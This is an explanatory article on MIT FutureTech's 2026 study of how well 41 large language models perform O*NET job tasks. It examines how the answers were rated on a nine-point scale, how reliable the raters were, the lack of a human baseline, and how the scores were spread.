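# "Minimally sufficient" AI work: what MIT FutureTech's 2026 study of job tasks found about quality

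## The study and the question of quality

In April 2026, MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a study of how well large language models (LLMs) perform ordinary job tasks. LLMs are AI systems that take in and produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers had 41 LLMs answer thousands of realistic tasks, then asked people who had worked in the relevant occupation to score the answers on a nine-point scale. About 60% of the answers scored 7 or higher, meaning the rater thought a manager would accept them without edits. An enlarged version of the study followed in July.

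A score of 7 is labeled "minimally sufficient". The 60% figure covers all answers that scored 7 or higher, including those that raters placed at or above the level of an average worker, though the press likened the result to a "disenchanted intern". The quality of unedited answers is relevant to the old question of whether a machine takes over a piece of work or helps the person who does it.

### MIT FutureTech and its funders

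MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and its Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE) formed FutureTech, according to Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, an article from the university's business school. Neil Thompson founded the group in 2019 and directs it. It has since attracted more than $25 million, according to his MIT IDE staff profile, *Neil Thompson*. The group says it studies the economic and technical trends that drive progress in computing, and it especially values measuring how fast new capabilities emerge. That interest shapes the study, which gives more space to the speed of AI progress than to the quality of any one answer.

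All nine authors work at FutureTech. The lead author, Matthias Mertens, is a research scientist whose interests include firm productivity, market power and wages. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) lists two funders: Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and an unnamed "technology company". Readers therefore cannot check whether the company sells any of the 41 models. This matters less than it would in a contest between products, because the main figures pool models from many rival developers and the researchers did not tell the raters that AI had written the answers. But a company that sells AI would still have an interest in a high overall score, so the missing name is a real gap in the disclosure. FutureTech lists its general supporters as Open Philanthropy, the National Science Foundation, Accenture, IBM, an Air Force AI program at MIT and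 the MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

### O\*NET and its tasks

The tasks come from the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), a free public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors through a grant to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. It contains more than 900 occupation profiles and more than 19,000 task statements, according to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*. Its maintainers update it every quarter.

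A task statement is a single general line, such as "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes." Nobody can grade an AI on that line because it gives no restaurant, order or tax rate. FutureTech therefore needed task instances, which are concrete, self-contained examples of an O\*NET task. The instance for this line describes a restaurant whose payment system has failed. The model has to write three bills for a party of five, with half-price appetizers before six o'clock, a free plate of nachos, a gift card, and different tax rates for food and alcohol.

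Mertens and colleagues started with the 18,786 task statements in release 29.2 of the database and used GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to pick out those where an LLM might save at least 10% of a worker's time. That left 11,768 tasks, or 62.6%. They dropped 232 of these because they could not generate enough valid instances, and the remaining 11,536 make up the survey pool. The results do not extend to purely physical work, and "most tasks" in the study means most tasks in this pool.

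Much other research on AI and work uses the same database, and researchers who use it have pointed out its weaknesses. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, thought it unclear how far an occupation can be broken down into tasks, since a list can leave out tacit skills needed to do the work competently. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) of Anthropic, which makes Claude, added that O\*NET is static and centered on the United States, so it cannot capture new tasks that AI may create. O\*NET is updated, but slowly. Release 31.0, published in August 2026, updated the "emerging tasks" for 49 occupations, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026). The FutureTech study uses release 29.2, so it does not include those changes.

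### Substitution and assistance

Economists distinguish between substitution, also called automation, in which AI output replaces the worker's own effort on a task, and assistance, or augmentation, in which the output helps a worker who still edits or completes it. Both terms describe tasks rather than whole jobs. A job consists of many tasks, and AI can take over some, help with others and leave the rest unchanged.

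The distinction between the two is less sharp in practice. Martin Fleming, who co-wrote the study, prefers to think of a spectrum from no automation through partial to full automation, as Krass reported in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* Fleming thinks full automation is limited to a relatively small number of tasks and partial automation is pervasive.

Where a task falls on that spectrum depends partly on how much repair the output needs. Suppose an LLM drafts a status report for a client. If the figures are muddled and half the sections need rewriting, the draft may save the project manager some time, but the project manager is still writing the report. If the client would accept the draft as it stands, the project manager has little left to do on that task beyond reading it through. The nine-point scale separates these two cases, with scores of 4 to 6 meaning "useful with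 edits" and scores of 7 to 9 meaning "useful as is". Mertens and colleagues therefore treat a score of 7 or more as their main measure of a task's automation potential.

"Potential" is the right word because an acceptable unedited answer makes substitution feasible in terms of quality but does not determine whether it happens. A worker may polish an answer that was already good enough, or send off a poor one unread. An employer may accept worse work than before if it is cheap enough. An LLM also needs someone to give it the facts before it can produce a usable answer. The study's task instances always include them, but a real workplace often does not provide them. Mertens told Murray that the success rates do not imply that a corresponding share of tasks "can or should be automated today."

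### What earlier studies measured

Before the FutureTech study, most large-scale research on AI and jobs did not measure quality. One approach estimates exposure, or how many tasks AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if an LLM, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half at equivalent quality. They estimated that an LLM alone could do this for about 15% of worker tasks in the United States, and that additional software would raise the share to between 47% and 56%.

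Quality appears in that definition only as a premise. The annotators judged how much time an LLM would save, assuming that the output would be equivalent, in the sense that its recipient "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". They did not grade finished work, and most of them did not come from the occupations concerned. Some were the paper's own authors, others were contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4 supplied a parallel set of labels. On the narrower question of which tasks an LLM could speed up without extra software, GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed 81% of the time, but the correlation between their labels was only 0.22. Because some 85% of tasks fell outside the category, two annotators who labeled at random in those proportions would agree about three-quarters of the time.

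Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They wrote that labeling an occupation's tasks well requires workers from that occupation, or at least people who know its tasks in depth. They also defined exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", so a high exposure figure is consistent with AI either replacing many workers or assisting them.

Another approach looks at how people use AI. Handa and colleagues used Claude to sort conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, by O\*NET task and by how the user worked with the model. They counted a conversation as automation if the user handed over a whole task, such as formatting a document, or kept relaying error messages while debugging. They counted it as augmentation if the user drafted something with Claude over several turns, asked for an explanation, or had their own work checked.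 In data collected in December 2024 and January 2025, they classed 43% of conversations as automation and 57% as augmentation.

These figures describe only behavior inside the chat window, so Handa and colleagues could not observe whether users copied an answer unchanged into a document, checked it against other sources or took it only as inspiration. They suspected that the true share of augmentation was higher than 57%, because some users who seemed to delegate a task would have edited the answer afterwards. The missing information seriously limits what the data can show about whether AI replaces or assists people, because the edits that distinguish the two mostly happen outside the chat.

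Companies can build Claude into their own software through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to the model automatically. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 77% of API transcripts showed automation patterns and 12% showed augmentation, while the split on Claude.ai was nearly even. Using data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that the rate of augmentation had risen slightly in both channels. The quality of unedited output matters most in API use, because the output often goes directly to customers or into another program. However, a transcript shows only that a business delegated the task, so usage data alone cannot establish whether the answer was good.

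The FutureTech study addresses that gap. Its raters, who needed at least six months of experience in the occupation, judged actual answers to specific tasks. Unlike the usage data, the study contains no information on whether or how anyone would use the answers. The method had some precedent. Mertens and colleagues cite GDPval, an OpenAI evaluation, as related work that covered an order of magnitude fewer occupations.

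### The April and July versions

The first version, dated March 2026 and published in April, was an interim report on a survey that had begun in September 2025 and was still running. Its subtitle starts with "Preliminary Findings". FutureTech's publication page lists the expanded version of July 21 under the same title, so the two are easy to confuse.

| | April version | July version |
|---|---|---|
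| O\*NET tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Task instances | about 3,400 (inferred from five ratings per instance) | 12,078 |
| Ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Models tested | 41, released June 2023 to August 2025 | the same 41 |
| Progress of the best models, mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025 | from about 50% to 65% success on tasks of three to four hours | from about 60% to over 70% success on tasks of about an hour and a half |
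| Projected success on most text-based tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

"Success" in the table means a score of 7 or higher, and the hours are the time a human would need. The two versions use tasks of different lengths in the row on progress, so the higher percentages in the July column are not evidence that the models did better in the second round.

The larger sample matters mainly for coverage. Mertens and colleagues acknowledged in the first version that their sample leaned toward occupations that are easy to survey. Its occupations had a median wage of $29 an hour, against $33 for the full target set, and it included too few jobs that require a postgraduate degree. They thought it plausible that hard-to-survey occupations are also hard to automate, which would make the early success rates too high. The July version has three and a half times as many ratings and roughly twice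 as many tasks. This should reduce the problem but not remove it, since 6,648 tasks are still only about 58% of the original pool of 11,536.

The additional ratings did not cover any newer models. The 41 LLMs range from GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Meta's Llama 2 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the newest came out in August 2025. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and 4.6 before even the April version of the study appeared. Since the study found that newer models scored higher than older ones, its ratings probably understate how well current systems would do on the same tasks.

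The paper's title refers to its main thesis about how AI improves. Mertens and colleagues argue that progress resembles a "rising tide", which lifts performance on short and long tasks together. They find little sign of "crashing waves", in which models would go abruptly from failing to succeeding on a narrow set of tasks. Their evidence is that success rates fall by only six or seven percentage points when a task takes ten times as long. The quality finding is separate, because success rates could decline just as gradually from a much lower starting point. A reader can therefore doubt the rising-tide thesis and still accept the quality ratings.

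## How an output was judged good enough

Mertens and colleagues print the restaurant task and two of the answers to it, so it is a convenient example to follow from the O\*NET database to a score. GPT-4 classified the task as suitable for the study, GPT-5 wrote the details, several LLMs answered, and a worker from the occupation scored the answers. Each step could raise or lower the acceptance rate, the share of answers that scored 7 or higher.

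### Selecting the tasks

To find tasks on which an LLM could save enough time, the researchers had GPT-4 sort every task statement into one of five bands, from savings of 10% or less to more than 75%. They gave surgery and hands-on equipment repair as examples of the lowest band and drafting emails as an example of the highest. They kept every task above the lowest band, including the restaurant checks.

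Excluding the tasks on which an LLM is least useful raises the acceptance rate above what a sample of all work would give. GPT-4 also had to count only savings that left the quality of the work unchanged, so tasks that LLMs do badly were less likely to be included. This second effect is probably small because 10% is a low threshold, which an LLM can meet just by helping to document a laboratory experiment. Mertens and colleagues accept the restriction and write that they "do not claim rapid automation potential across all human work."

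### Writing the instances

GPT-5 then turned each task statement into six instances of no more than 150 words. The researchers asked for each instance to describe a single situation that could come up in a regular workplace, at a difficulty suited to an experienced worker. For manual and vocational jobs, they wanted plain language and nothing that looked like an exam.

GPT-5 also screened the instances. It rejected an instance if the answer would have to be something other than text, if the instance referred to information it did not contain, or if it covered too little of the original task. In one example from the screening prompt, a home health aide's task is to help clients bathe, eat and dress, and writing a procedure for helping clients eat covers at most a tenth of that. GPT-5 tried up to ten times per task to replace rejected instances, which left a pool of 69,216. The restaurant instance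 passed the screening even though it calls for three *handwritten* checks, which no LLM can produce, so a server would still have to copy the text out by hand.

A more serious concern is that each instance comes with all the facts. A real server would have to type in every price, both tax rates and the free nachos before an LLM could help, and on a five-minute job the typing might take as long as the sums. The problem is bigger for longer tasks. In one four-hour instance, a project manager has to prepare a status presentation, and the LLM is told that one system shows the project as 65% complete while the finance department's figure is 58%. A real project manager might spend a good part of the four hours discovering that. Supplying the facts makes the tasks easier than the work they represent, and probably raises scores.

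Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out work that involves opening and editing files, navigating software or going back and forth with other people. They respond that raters had to confirm that an instance was realistic and representative of the O\*NET task before scoring any answers to it. If a rater objected, the researchers replaced the instance with another. This check guards well against scenarios that would never happen, but less well against real ones that never arrive so neatly written up, because a worker can recognize a situation as realistic without considering that someone would first have to collect the facts.

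GPT-5 both wrote the questions and was one of the 41 models that answered them, which is also a little odd. A problem may be easier for LLMs when another LLM has written it, listing the requirements and deliverables, than when a manager has written it in a hurry. But some of the researchers' instructions made the tasks harder, such as telling GPT-5 to test "advanced knowledge and practical expertise". Most real restaurant checks are simpler than the ones it wrote.

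### Producing the answers

Five of the 41 LLMs answered each instance. All five received the same prompt, which assigned them the occupation and task and asked for a clear, well-structured answer of no more than 700 words. The researchers left the models on their default settings so that differences in score would reflect the models and not prompt-writing skill.

The study scored one answer to one general-purpose prompt, which probably lowers the acceptance rate somewhat. Someone who uses an LLM at work can rephrase a request that went badly, or point out a mistake and ask for a new version.

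The word limit matters most for large tasks. In one instance, which a rater estimated would take a human about a week, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership program for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees and a program budget of $150,000. The design must include selection criteria, a curriculum, a plan for involving managers and a measurement plan, among other things. An answer of 700 words can only outline such a program. The rater's estimate presumably covers designing it properly, so the duration and the score may refer to different pieces of work.

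In the July version, 84% of the answers were under 600 words, which suggests that the limit seldom cut a model short. But GPT-5 had instructions to write instances that a high-quality answer could cover in three pages, and the prompt for the models included an instruction to be shorter if possible. A model may have stopped at 550 words because of that instruction. Short answers could lower scores by leaving out detail that a worker might need, or raise them by containing fewer statements that could be wrong.

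### The raters

The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Besides the six months of experience, raters needed to live in the United States and have an approval rating of at least 75% on the site. The experience requirement ruled out 21% of the people who tried to take the survey. Those who qualified picked a task from a list for their occupation, confirmed that they understood the instance, and scored the five answers. They were then asked whether they had enough information and context to judge, and the researchers kept only the ratings of those who said they did.

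Two members of the FutureTech team later examined 45,796 of the ratings more closely in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026). The ratings came from about 9,200 workers, or about five each, so a typical rater scored the answers to only one instance. A strict rater would give all five answers lower scores.

Most raters' experience is self-reported. Someone who has never waited tables could claim to have done so, and would probably miss more mistakes, which would raise the acceptance rate. Mertens and colleagues could directly verify the work history of some participants in a subset of occupations. They found no meaningful difference between these people's responses and those of participants who had only passed the survey's indirect checks. This is decent evidence against widespread fraud, but it doesn't show whether six months in a job is enough to judge a week's worth of work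 in it.

The form that Lyu and Thompson reproduce describes each answer as a colleague's work and doesn't mention AI. This should keep raters' general feelings about AI out of the scores, but only if they don't guess that AI wrote the answers. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 people, mostly librarians and research support staff, tried to tell whether each of three plans for handling research data came from a human or an LLM. Only three recognized the text from a GPT model as AI-written, while 15 recognized the text from a Llama model. Those participants knew that AI was a possibility. FutureTech's raters had no such hint, but they read five LLM answers in a row. Some probably guessed, and if they marked down answers they recognized as AI-written, the models with the most obvious style lost the most.

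### The nine-point scale

Raters scored each answer on several qualities, including relevance, factual accuracy and tone. The acceptance rate comes from a separate question about how a manager would view the response overall, with these nine options:

| Score | Band | What the answer requires | Reading in the July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not useful | Complete rework, starting over from scratch | – |
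| 2 | Not useful | Extensive rework, changing almost everything | – |
| 3 | Not useful | Substantial rework, changing most elements | – |
| 4 | Useful with edits | Major edits | Assistance |
| 5 | Useful with edits | Moderate edits | Assistance |
| 6 | Useful with edits | Minor edits | Assistance |
| 7 | Useful as is | No edits to be minimally sufficient | Potential automation |
| 8 | Useful as is | No edits to be of average quality | Potential automation |
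| 9 | Useful as is | No edits to be of superior quality | Potential automation |

Scores up to 6 describe how much editing an answer needs, and scores from 7 upward describe how good it is. As a result, the better piece of writing does not always get the higher score. An excellent report with one wrong figure needs a minor edit and should get a 6, while a dull report with no errors gets a 7. This makes sense if the aim is to find out whether the task can be done without a worker, since even a small correction requires someone to notice that it is needed.

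The border between 6 and 7 also depends on the rater's temperament. In Mertens and colleagues' longer label, a 6 also means that the answer "needs some refinement", which is true of almost any text. A perfectionist could give a 6 to work that a busier colleague would accept. This is less worrying because the accepted answers were not bunched at the border; only about a tenth of all answers scored exactly 7.

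Raters also had to guess what an imaginary manager would accept, and they may have had very different bosses in mind. Imagined approval is probably easier to get than real approval, because a real manager has to answer for the mistakes. The study included no real managers, so it can't confirm or refute this. Mertens and colleagues do defend the related choice to judge only the finished output, not the process behind it. They argue that many workplaces assess tasks that way, and where the output is an imperfect guide to performance, they expect random noise in the scores but no material bias.

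### The restaurant bill

The calamari in the restaurant instance costs $12. The guests ordered before six o'clock, so the happy-hour discount brings it down to $6. Guests 1 and 2 share it with guests 4 and 5, so Check A and Check C should each show $3.

Mertens and colleagues present a good and a bad answer for splitting a $6 plate between two checks. The good answer puts $3 on each check. The bad one puts $6 on each, next to a note that the happy-hour discount applies, so the guests would pay $12 for the plate, plus 8% tax on the extra $6.

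| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Check A | $59.84 | $63.08 |
| Check B | $8.76 | $8.76 |
| Check C | $9.84 | $13.08 |
| All three | $78.44 | $84.92 |

Everything else in the bad answer is right. It leaves the nachos untaxed, deducts the gift card after tax and applies the higher rate to the alcohol. The subtotals add up because the model carried the wrong price through correctly, so a rater who checked only the addition would miss the error. To catch it, the rater has to go back to the order and work out what half a discounted calamari costs.

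The score depends on whether the rater notices the $6.48 overcharge. A server could fix the two checks in a minute, so a rater who notices the error might reasonably call it a minor edit and give a 6. A rater who misses it sees a tidy, complete answer and has every reason to give a 7, 8 or 9. The acceptance rate counts a 7 as a success and a 6 as a failure, the same as an unusable answer. If the rater gives a 6, the answer counts only toward AI's potential to assist with the task, not its potential to automate it.

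It is unclear how carefully raters looked for such errors. Mertens and colleagues do not print the questionnaire, and in describing the survey they mention no answer key and no requirement to redo calculations or look anything up. Raters did have to think about accuracy, since they either scored it separately or marked it as not applicable, which they did in about 6% of the 4,501 ratings that Lyu and Thompson set aside for testing. But they could score accuracy on a general impression, and someone paid to complete a survey has less reason to check than a server who will have to deal with the guests.

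Some errors are much harder to see than one involving the price of calamari. In another instance, a tutor has to help a student correct a bibliography entry for a journal article, including its DOI, a permanent identifier for publications. An invented DOI looks like a real one, so somebody has to search for it to tell the difference.

When raters miss errors, the acceptance rate rises. Raters can also mark down correct answers, for example if they wrongly think half the calamari costs $6. But overlooking a mistake takes less effort than imagining one, so rater errors probably raise the acceptance rate overall. The size of this effect can't be determined from the ratings alone.

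### Answer order and discarded data

Early in the survey, every rater saw the five answers in a fixed order. People may judge the first answer they read differently from the fifth, so the researchers began randomizing the order in February 2026. In the July version, 12,640 of the 60,845 ratings come from the fixed-order period.

Mertens and colleagues tested whether this affected their results, using the April data, in which three-quarters of the ratings had a fixed order. Their analysis focused on how success varies with task duration, but it also gives a rough estimate of the effect on the acceptance rate. For a task of two and a half hours, the median in that sample, their estimates imply a rate of about 60% with a fixed order and 61% with a random one. Correcting the fixed-order ratings for position gave a rate between 57% and 58%. These differences are small. Lyu and Thompson likewise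 found that an answer's position accounted for less than 1% of the variation in workers' scores. Order could matter more in comparisons between models, because some models appeared in certain positions more often than others.

The researchers discarded 34.6% of the data in the April version and 43% in the July version. They excluded people who failed more than one of four attention checks, rushed through the pages, contradicted themselves, gave implausible estimates of how long a task takes, or gave scores that hardly varied from one answer to the next.

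The quality screens removed 43% of the data, but keeping careless responses would have been worse. Lyu and Thompson describe the screens as preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to them in advance, which makes it harder to choose exclusions that produce a desired result. The rule about repetitive scores is the one most likely to affect the acceptance rate directly. Someone who gives five 8s in a row may not have read the answers, or may have read five good ones. Since high scores were more common than low ones, the rule probably removed more strings of high scores, so if it affected the acceptance rate, it probably lowered it. Careless responses are common in paid online surveys, and some inattentive raters will still have passed the screens.

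### How far the ratings can be trusted

Only one person rated each answer, so there is no way to tell whether a 4 reflects a poor answer or a harsh rater. Lyu and Thompson tested how much this matters by splitting each occupation's ratings into two groups and checking whether occupations that did well in one group also did well in the other (a split-half test). The result was 0.093, which is close to no agreement, while 1 would mean perfect agreement.

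That is a strong reason to be careful with rankings of individual occupations. It matters less for the overall 60%, because harsh and generous raters largely offset each other across tens of thousands of ratings. Their errors would not cancel out if raters were too generous on average, for instance because most of them did not check facts.

Lyu and Thompson provide some indirect evidence on this by comparing the workers' scores with those of LLM judges in 33 configurations, which differed in the model, the prompt or the training. The workers accepted 61.1% of the 4,501 answers. The AI judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9% of the same answers, with a median of 43.9%, and 29 of the 33 gave lower scores than the workers on average. Claude Opus 4.7 was the strictest, scoring 86% of the answers lower than the worker had. At the other extreme, Llama 3.3 gave nearly every answer an 8.

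The comparison shows that the acceptance rate depends heavily on who does the grading, even when the answers and the scale stay the same. It does not show that the workers were too lenient. A judge that rejects 97% of answers is hard to take at face value, and Lyu and Thompson treat the workers' ratings as the target for the AI judges to match, though they add that these ratings are not an objective standard. With one rating per answer and no answer key, nobody can determine who was right when a worker and an AI judge disagreed.

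Lyu and Thompson also found evidence about what raters were responding to. They trained a simple statistical formula to predict scores from the words in an answer, without any information about the task. When a worker had scored two answers to the same instance differently, the formula identified the one the worker preferred about 64% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best AI judge reached 66%. An even simpler formula, using only an answer's length and position in the sequence, reached 59%.

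The formula's inputs don't include the order, so it can't be used to check what the calamari should cost. Its predictions of workers' preferences must come from vocabulary, length and style. Raters may have rewarded answers that looked professional. Alternatively, better models may have a recognizable way of writing and also make fewer mistakes, in which case style would predict quality without being the reason for the score. Lyu and Thompson note that the formula's predictions may partly have reflected which model wrote the answer. Both explanations are probably partly true, and telling them apart would require answers that someone had independently checked for correctness.

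### The missing human baseline

All the answers in the study came from LLMs. The researchers did not mix in answers written by people who do these jobs, so nobody knows what share of human work the same raters would have scored 7 or higher.

The lack of a human baseline is the largest gap in the design, because the 60% is hard to interpret without one. If human workers had scored 7 or higher 95% of the time, the LLMs would be far behind them. If the human figure were 65%, the LLMs would be nearly level. The study's results are compatible with either. Even experienced people might not get close to 100%, since a server adding up three checks by hand in the middle of dinner could easily make the calamari mistake too.

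The labels for scores of 8 and 9 refer to average and superior quality, which Mertens and colleagues interpret in relation to a human worker, but each rater has to imagine that worker. One rater may think of the best person on the team and another of the colleague whose work always needs fixing. The label for an 8 also doesn't specify whose average it means, so a rater who has just read five answers could take it to mean average for that group. A passable answer looks better next to a bad one, and the groups included outdated and very small models alongside the best ones available.

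Human answers would have helped with several of the other problems too. A generous rater, an imaginary manager and a 700-word limit would affect human and AI work alike, so the difference between the two acceptance rates would be more reliable than either rate alone. Some other evaluations grade AI output against a professional's work on the same task.

Collecting human answers for comparison would be expensive. The average instance in the April version would take a person nearly 12 hours, so even a thousand answers would require about 12,000 hours of skilled work. But a few hundred of the shorter instances, including the restaurant checks, would have been enough to estimate roughly how often people meet the same standard.

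## How the ratings were spread above and below the bar

In the July version, Mertens and colleagues report that 60% of all the answers scored 7 or higher, 49.7% scored 8 or higher, and 27% scored 9. Raters therefore placed most of the acceptable answers above the minimum.

### Cumulative shares and separate bands

The three shares add up to 136.7% because they overlap. Each includes every answer that scored at or above its threshold, so an answer that scored 9 counts toward all three. Subtracting one share from another gives the proportion of answers with a particular score. 10.3% of answers scored exactly 7 (60% minus 49.7%), and 22.7% scored exactly 8 (49.7% minus 27%).

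| Score | Label | Share of answers | Approximate number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Not useful, or useful with edits | 40% | 24,300 |
| 7 | Minimally sufficient | 10.3% | 6,300 |
| 8 | Average-worker quality | 22.7% | 13,800 |
| 9 | Superior quality | 27% | 16,400 |

*The bands and counts are calculations from the published shares and the total of 60,845 ratings.*

The label "minimally sufficient" therefore fits only about one answer in ten. Among the answers that passed, 17% scored 7, 38% scored 8 and 45% scored 9. Fortune (2026) left out the words "or higher" when it reported that models "scored a 7" in roughly 65% of tasks. Mertens and colleagues make a similar omission in one passage, where they match each of the three shares to its quality label without adding "at least", as if 60% of the answers had been only minimally sufficient.

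The wording of the scale may be one reason why so few answers scored 7. To give a 7, a rater has to find nothing that needs changing and still think the answer is worse than an average worker's. This combination is unusual because whatever makes work below average will often suggest an edit, which would lower the score to 6, and a rater who sees nothing to fix may have no reason to go below 8. If the wording did have this effect, a plain scale from "poor" to "excellent" would have produced more 7s.

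### Why the median is still 7

The median score was 7 and the mean was 6.92, but 7 was the least common passing score in the table. The typical answer is therefore hard to describe as barely adequate, even though both averages make it look that way.

Of the 60,845 ratings, 40% were below 7 and 50.3% were 7 or below, so the median was 7 by a narrow margin. If about 200 of the 7s had been 8s, the median would have been 8, and the distribution would have looked practically the same. The median would then have supported a headline about "average-worker quality" as well as it now supports one about "minimally sufficient" work.

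The mean is misleading for a different reason. An answer that needs moderate edits (a 5) and one of superior quality (a 9) have a mean of 7, although neither was rated minimally sufficient. The mean also treats the nine labels as evenly spaced, but there is no particular reason to think that the step from "minor edits" to "no edits" is the same size as the one from "average" to "superior".

### The answers below the bar

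The mean is more useful for estimating how far the rejected answers fell short. The bands above fix the contribution of the 7s, 8s and 9s, so the remaining 40% must account for the rest:

(6.92 − 0.103 × 7 − 0.227 × 8 − 0.27 × 9) ÷ 0.40 ≈ 4.9

Rejected answers averaged 4.9, close to a 5, which is labelled "moderate edits". A worker would have had to revise the typical rejected answer before using it, but would not have had to start again.

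The 10th percentile of the scores was 4, so at most about a tenth of the answers fell in the "not useful" range of 1 to 3. The other rejected answers, roughly 30% of the total or more, scored between 4 and 6 and were useful with edits. The standard deviation of 1.94 is too large for every rejected answer to have scored between 4 and 6, so at least one or two percent of all answers must have scored below 4.

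A single small correction can separate an answer that scored 6 from one that scored 7, and the mean and standard deviation imply that between 8% and 23% of all answers scored 6. The acceptance rate is therefore quite sensitive to where the bar is set. It would fall from 60% to 49.7% if the standard were average-worker quality, and rise to between 68% and 83% if the standard allowed minor edits. These ranges are again calculated from published figures, and they assume the scores are accurate.

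One printed example shows how an answer can contain most of the work and still leave some to do. A hotel manager needs a staff schedule for a busy weekend, with no more than 760 hours of labor and at least 12 hours of rest between shifts. The answer the rater disliked gives the number of people on each shift and states, without showing it, that the schedule follows the rules. Its shifts add up to 402 hours, well within the limit, but the manager would have to do that sum. The manager would also have to assign people to shifts before checking their rest. The answer that Mertens and colleagues present as good uses placeholder names, lists each shift with its hours and gives a total of 514 hours.

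### The April figures

The April sample was less than a third of the size and produced nearly the same distribution. According to MIT's announcement of the study, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), LLMs completed 60% of the tasks at a level that a manager would describe as "minimally sufficient", and "only 26%" of the work was of "superior" quality. The announcement left out the share that was at least as good as an average worker's, so a reader could easily assume that the 34% of answers between the two figures were barely adequate.

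The curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the April ratings can be used to estimate the share scoring 8 or higher. Each curve gives the log-odds of reaching a threshold (the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) for a task of a given length. For small models, the log-odds of scoring 8 or higher are 0.292 − 0.239 × log₁₀(minutes). The median task in April took 150 minutes, which gives log-odds of −0.23 and a probability of 44%. The curve for large models gives 54%. Since the study included 20 large models and 21 small ones, the overall share is about 49%.

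The same method gives 60% for a score of 7 or higher and between 25% and 26% for a score of 9. The published figures are 60% and 26%, so the estimate of 49% is probably right to within one or two percentage points.

April's answers therefore divide into 40% below 7, about 11% at exactly 7, 23% at 8 and 26% at 9. The April mean was 6.88, so the answers below 7 averaged about 4.8. The 10th percentile was again 4, so again at most about a tenth of the answers were not useful. The July sample presumably contains most of the April ratings, so the match is not independent confirmation. But later ratings make up most of the July total, so the shares would have shifted noticeably if those ratings had followed a different pattern.

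### Acceptable, average and good work

Whether these results show that AI work is usually acceptable but rarely good depends on what "good" means.

If it means better than an average worker, the summary more or less holds, because 27% of the answers reached that level, though "rarely" is a strong word for that share. Most human work isn't better than average either, so a low share would not by itself mean that LLMs do worse than people.

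The summary is wrong if "good" means as good as an average worker's output. About half of all answers, and five out of six acceptable ones, reached that level. Comparison with an average worker seems the fairer test for most jobs, since average work is roughly what employers already get from their staff. The raters may have underestimated the average worker, but that objection to the scale applies equally to the claims that AI work is mediocre and that it is good.

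The summary "usually acceptable" is also too generous, because it suggests that a manager can rely on the answers, but 40% of them needed edits or a complete redo.

The work was more uneven than uniformly mediocre. The largest group of answers was not good enough to use unedited, the next largest was superior, and the smallest of the four groups was the one that barely met the bar. Someone who receives consistently mediocre reports can decide whether that quality will do, but if excellent and faulty reports are mixed together, they have to read each one to find out which it is.

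The ratings probably make the work look more uneven than it is, though it is hard to say by how much. Strict and generous raters give different scores to similar answers, and the rule that excluded people whose scores hardly varied may have spread the scores further.

### Strong and weak models in one figure

The mixture of models could also explain the unevenness. The 60% figure combines the ratings of all 41 LLMs, including old ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and small ones such as Llama 2 7B, which has about seven billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). Some of the newer models are even smaller, such as Google's Gemma 3 1B, with about one billion. If the strong models had written nearly all the superior answers and the weak ones nearly all the rejected ones, each model would be fairly consistent and the unevenness would come only from combining their ratings.

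The April curves offer a way to test this, because Mertens and colleagues also estimated how success varies with a model's size and release date together. They count a model as large if it has more than 100 billion parameters, though the parameter counts for some commercial models are estimates. The table applies their curves to a two-and-a-half-hour task.

| Models | Number of models | Below 7 | Exactly 7 | Exactly 8 | 9 |
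|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 2023–24 (e.g. Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 10 | 48% | 12% | 21% | 19% |
| Small, 2025 (e.g. Gemma 3 1B, GPT-5 mini) | 11 | 41% | 11% | 23% | 25% |
| Large, 2023–24 (e.g. GPT-4, Claude Opus 3) | 6 | 40% | 11% | 25% | 24% |
| Large, 2025 (e.g. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1) | 14 | 34% | 10% | 26% | 31% |

*Calculated from the published regression coefficients. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

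Pooling lowers the overall result. Large models from 2025 had an acceptance rate of about 66%, six points above the pooled figure. About 56% of their answers were of at least average-worker quality, so their median answer reached that level, while the median answer in the pooled data just missed it.

But pooling does not explain the unevenness. Even in the strongest group, about a third of the answers fell below the bar and nearly a third were superior. The large, newer models had fewer answers below the bar and more 8s and 9s than the small, older ones. Only 10% to 12% of answers in each group scored exactly 7, the barely adequate rating, so better models did not go through a stage where most of their answers were just good enough.

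The gaps between the groups are smaller than one might expect for models this different, partly because each row is an average. The group with Llama 2 7B also contains more capable models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, so its 52% acceptance rate probably overstates how well its weakest models did. Inconsistent raters would also shrink the gaps, since a good model that gets a harsh rater looks mediocre. The calculation also smooths the differences a little, because it assumes that newness helps large and small models equally in log-odds. Differences of a few points between the middle rows mean little.

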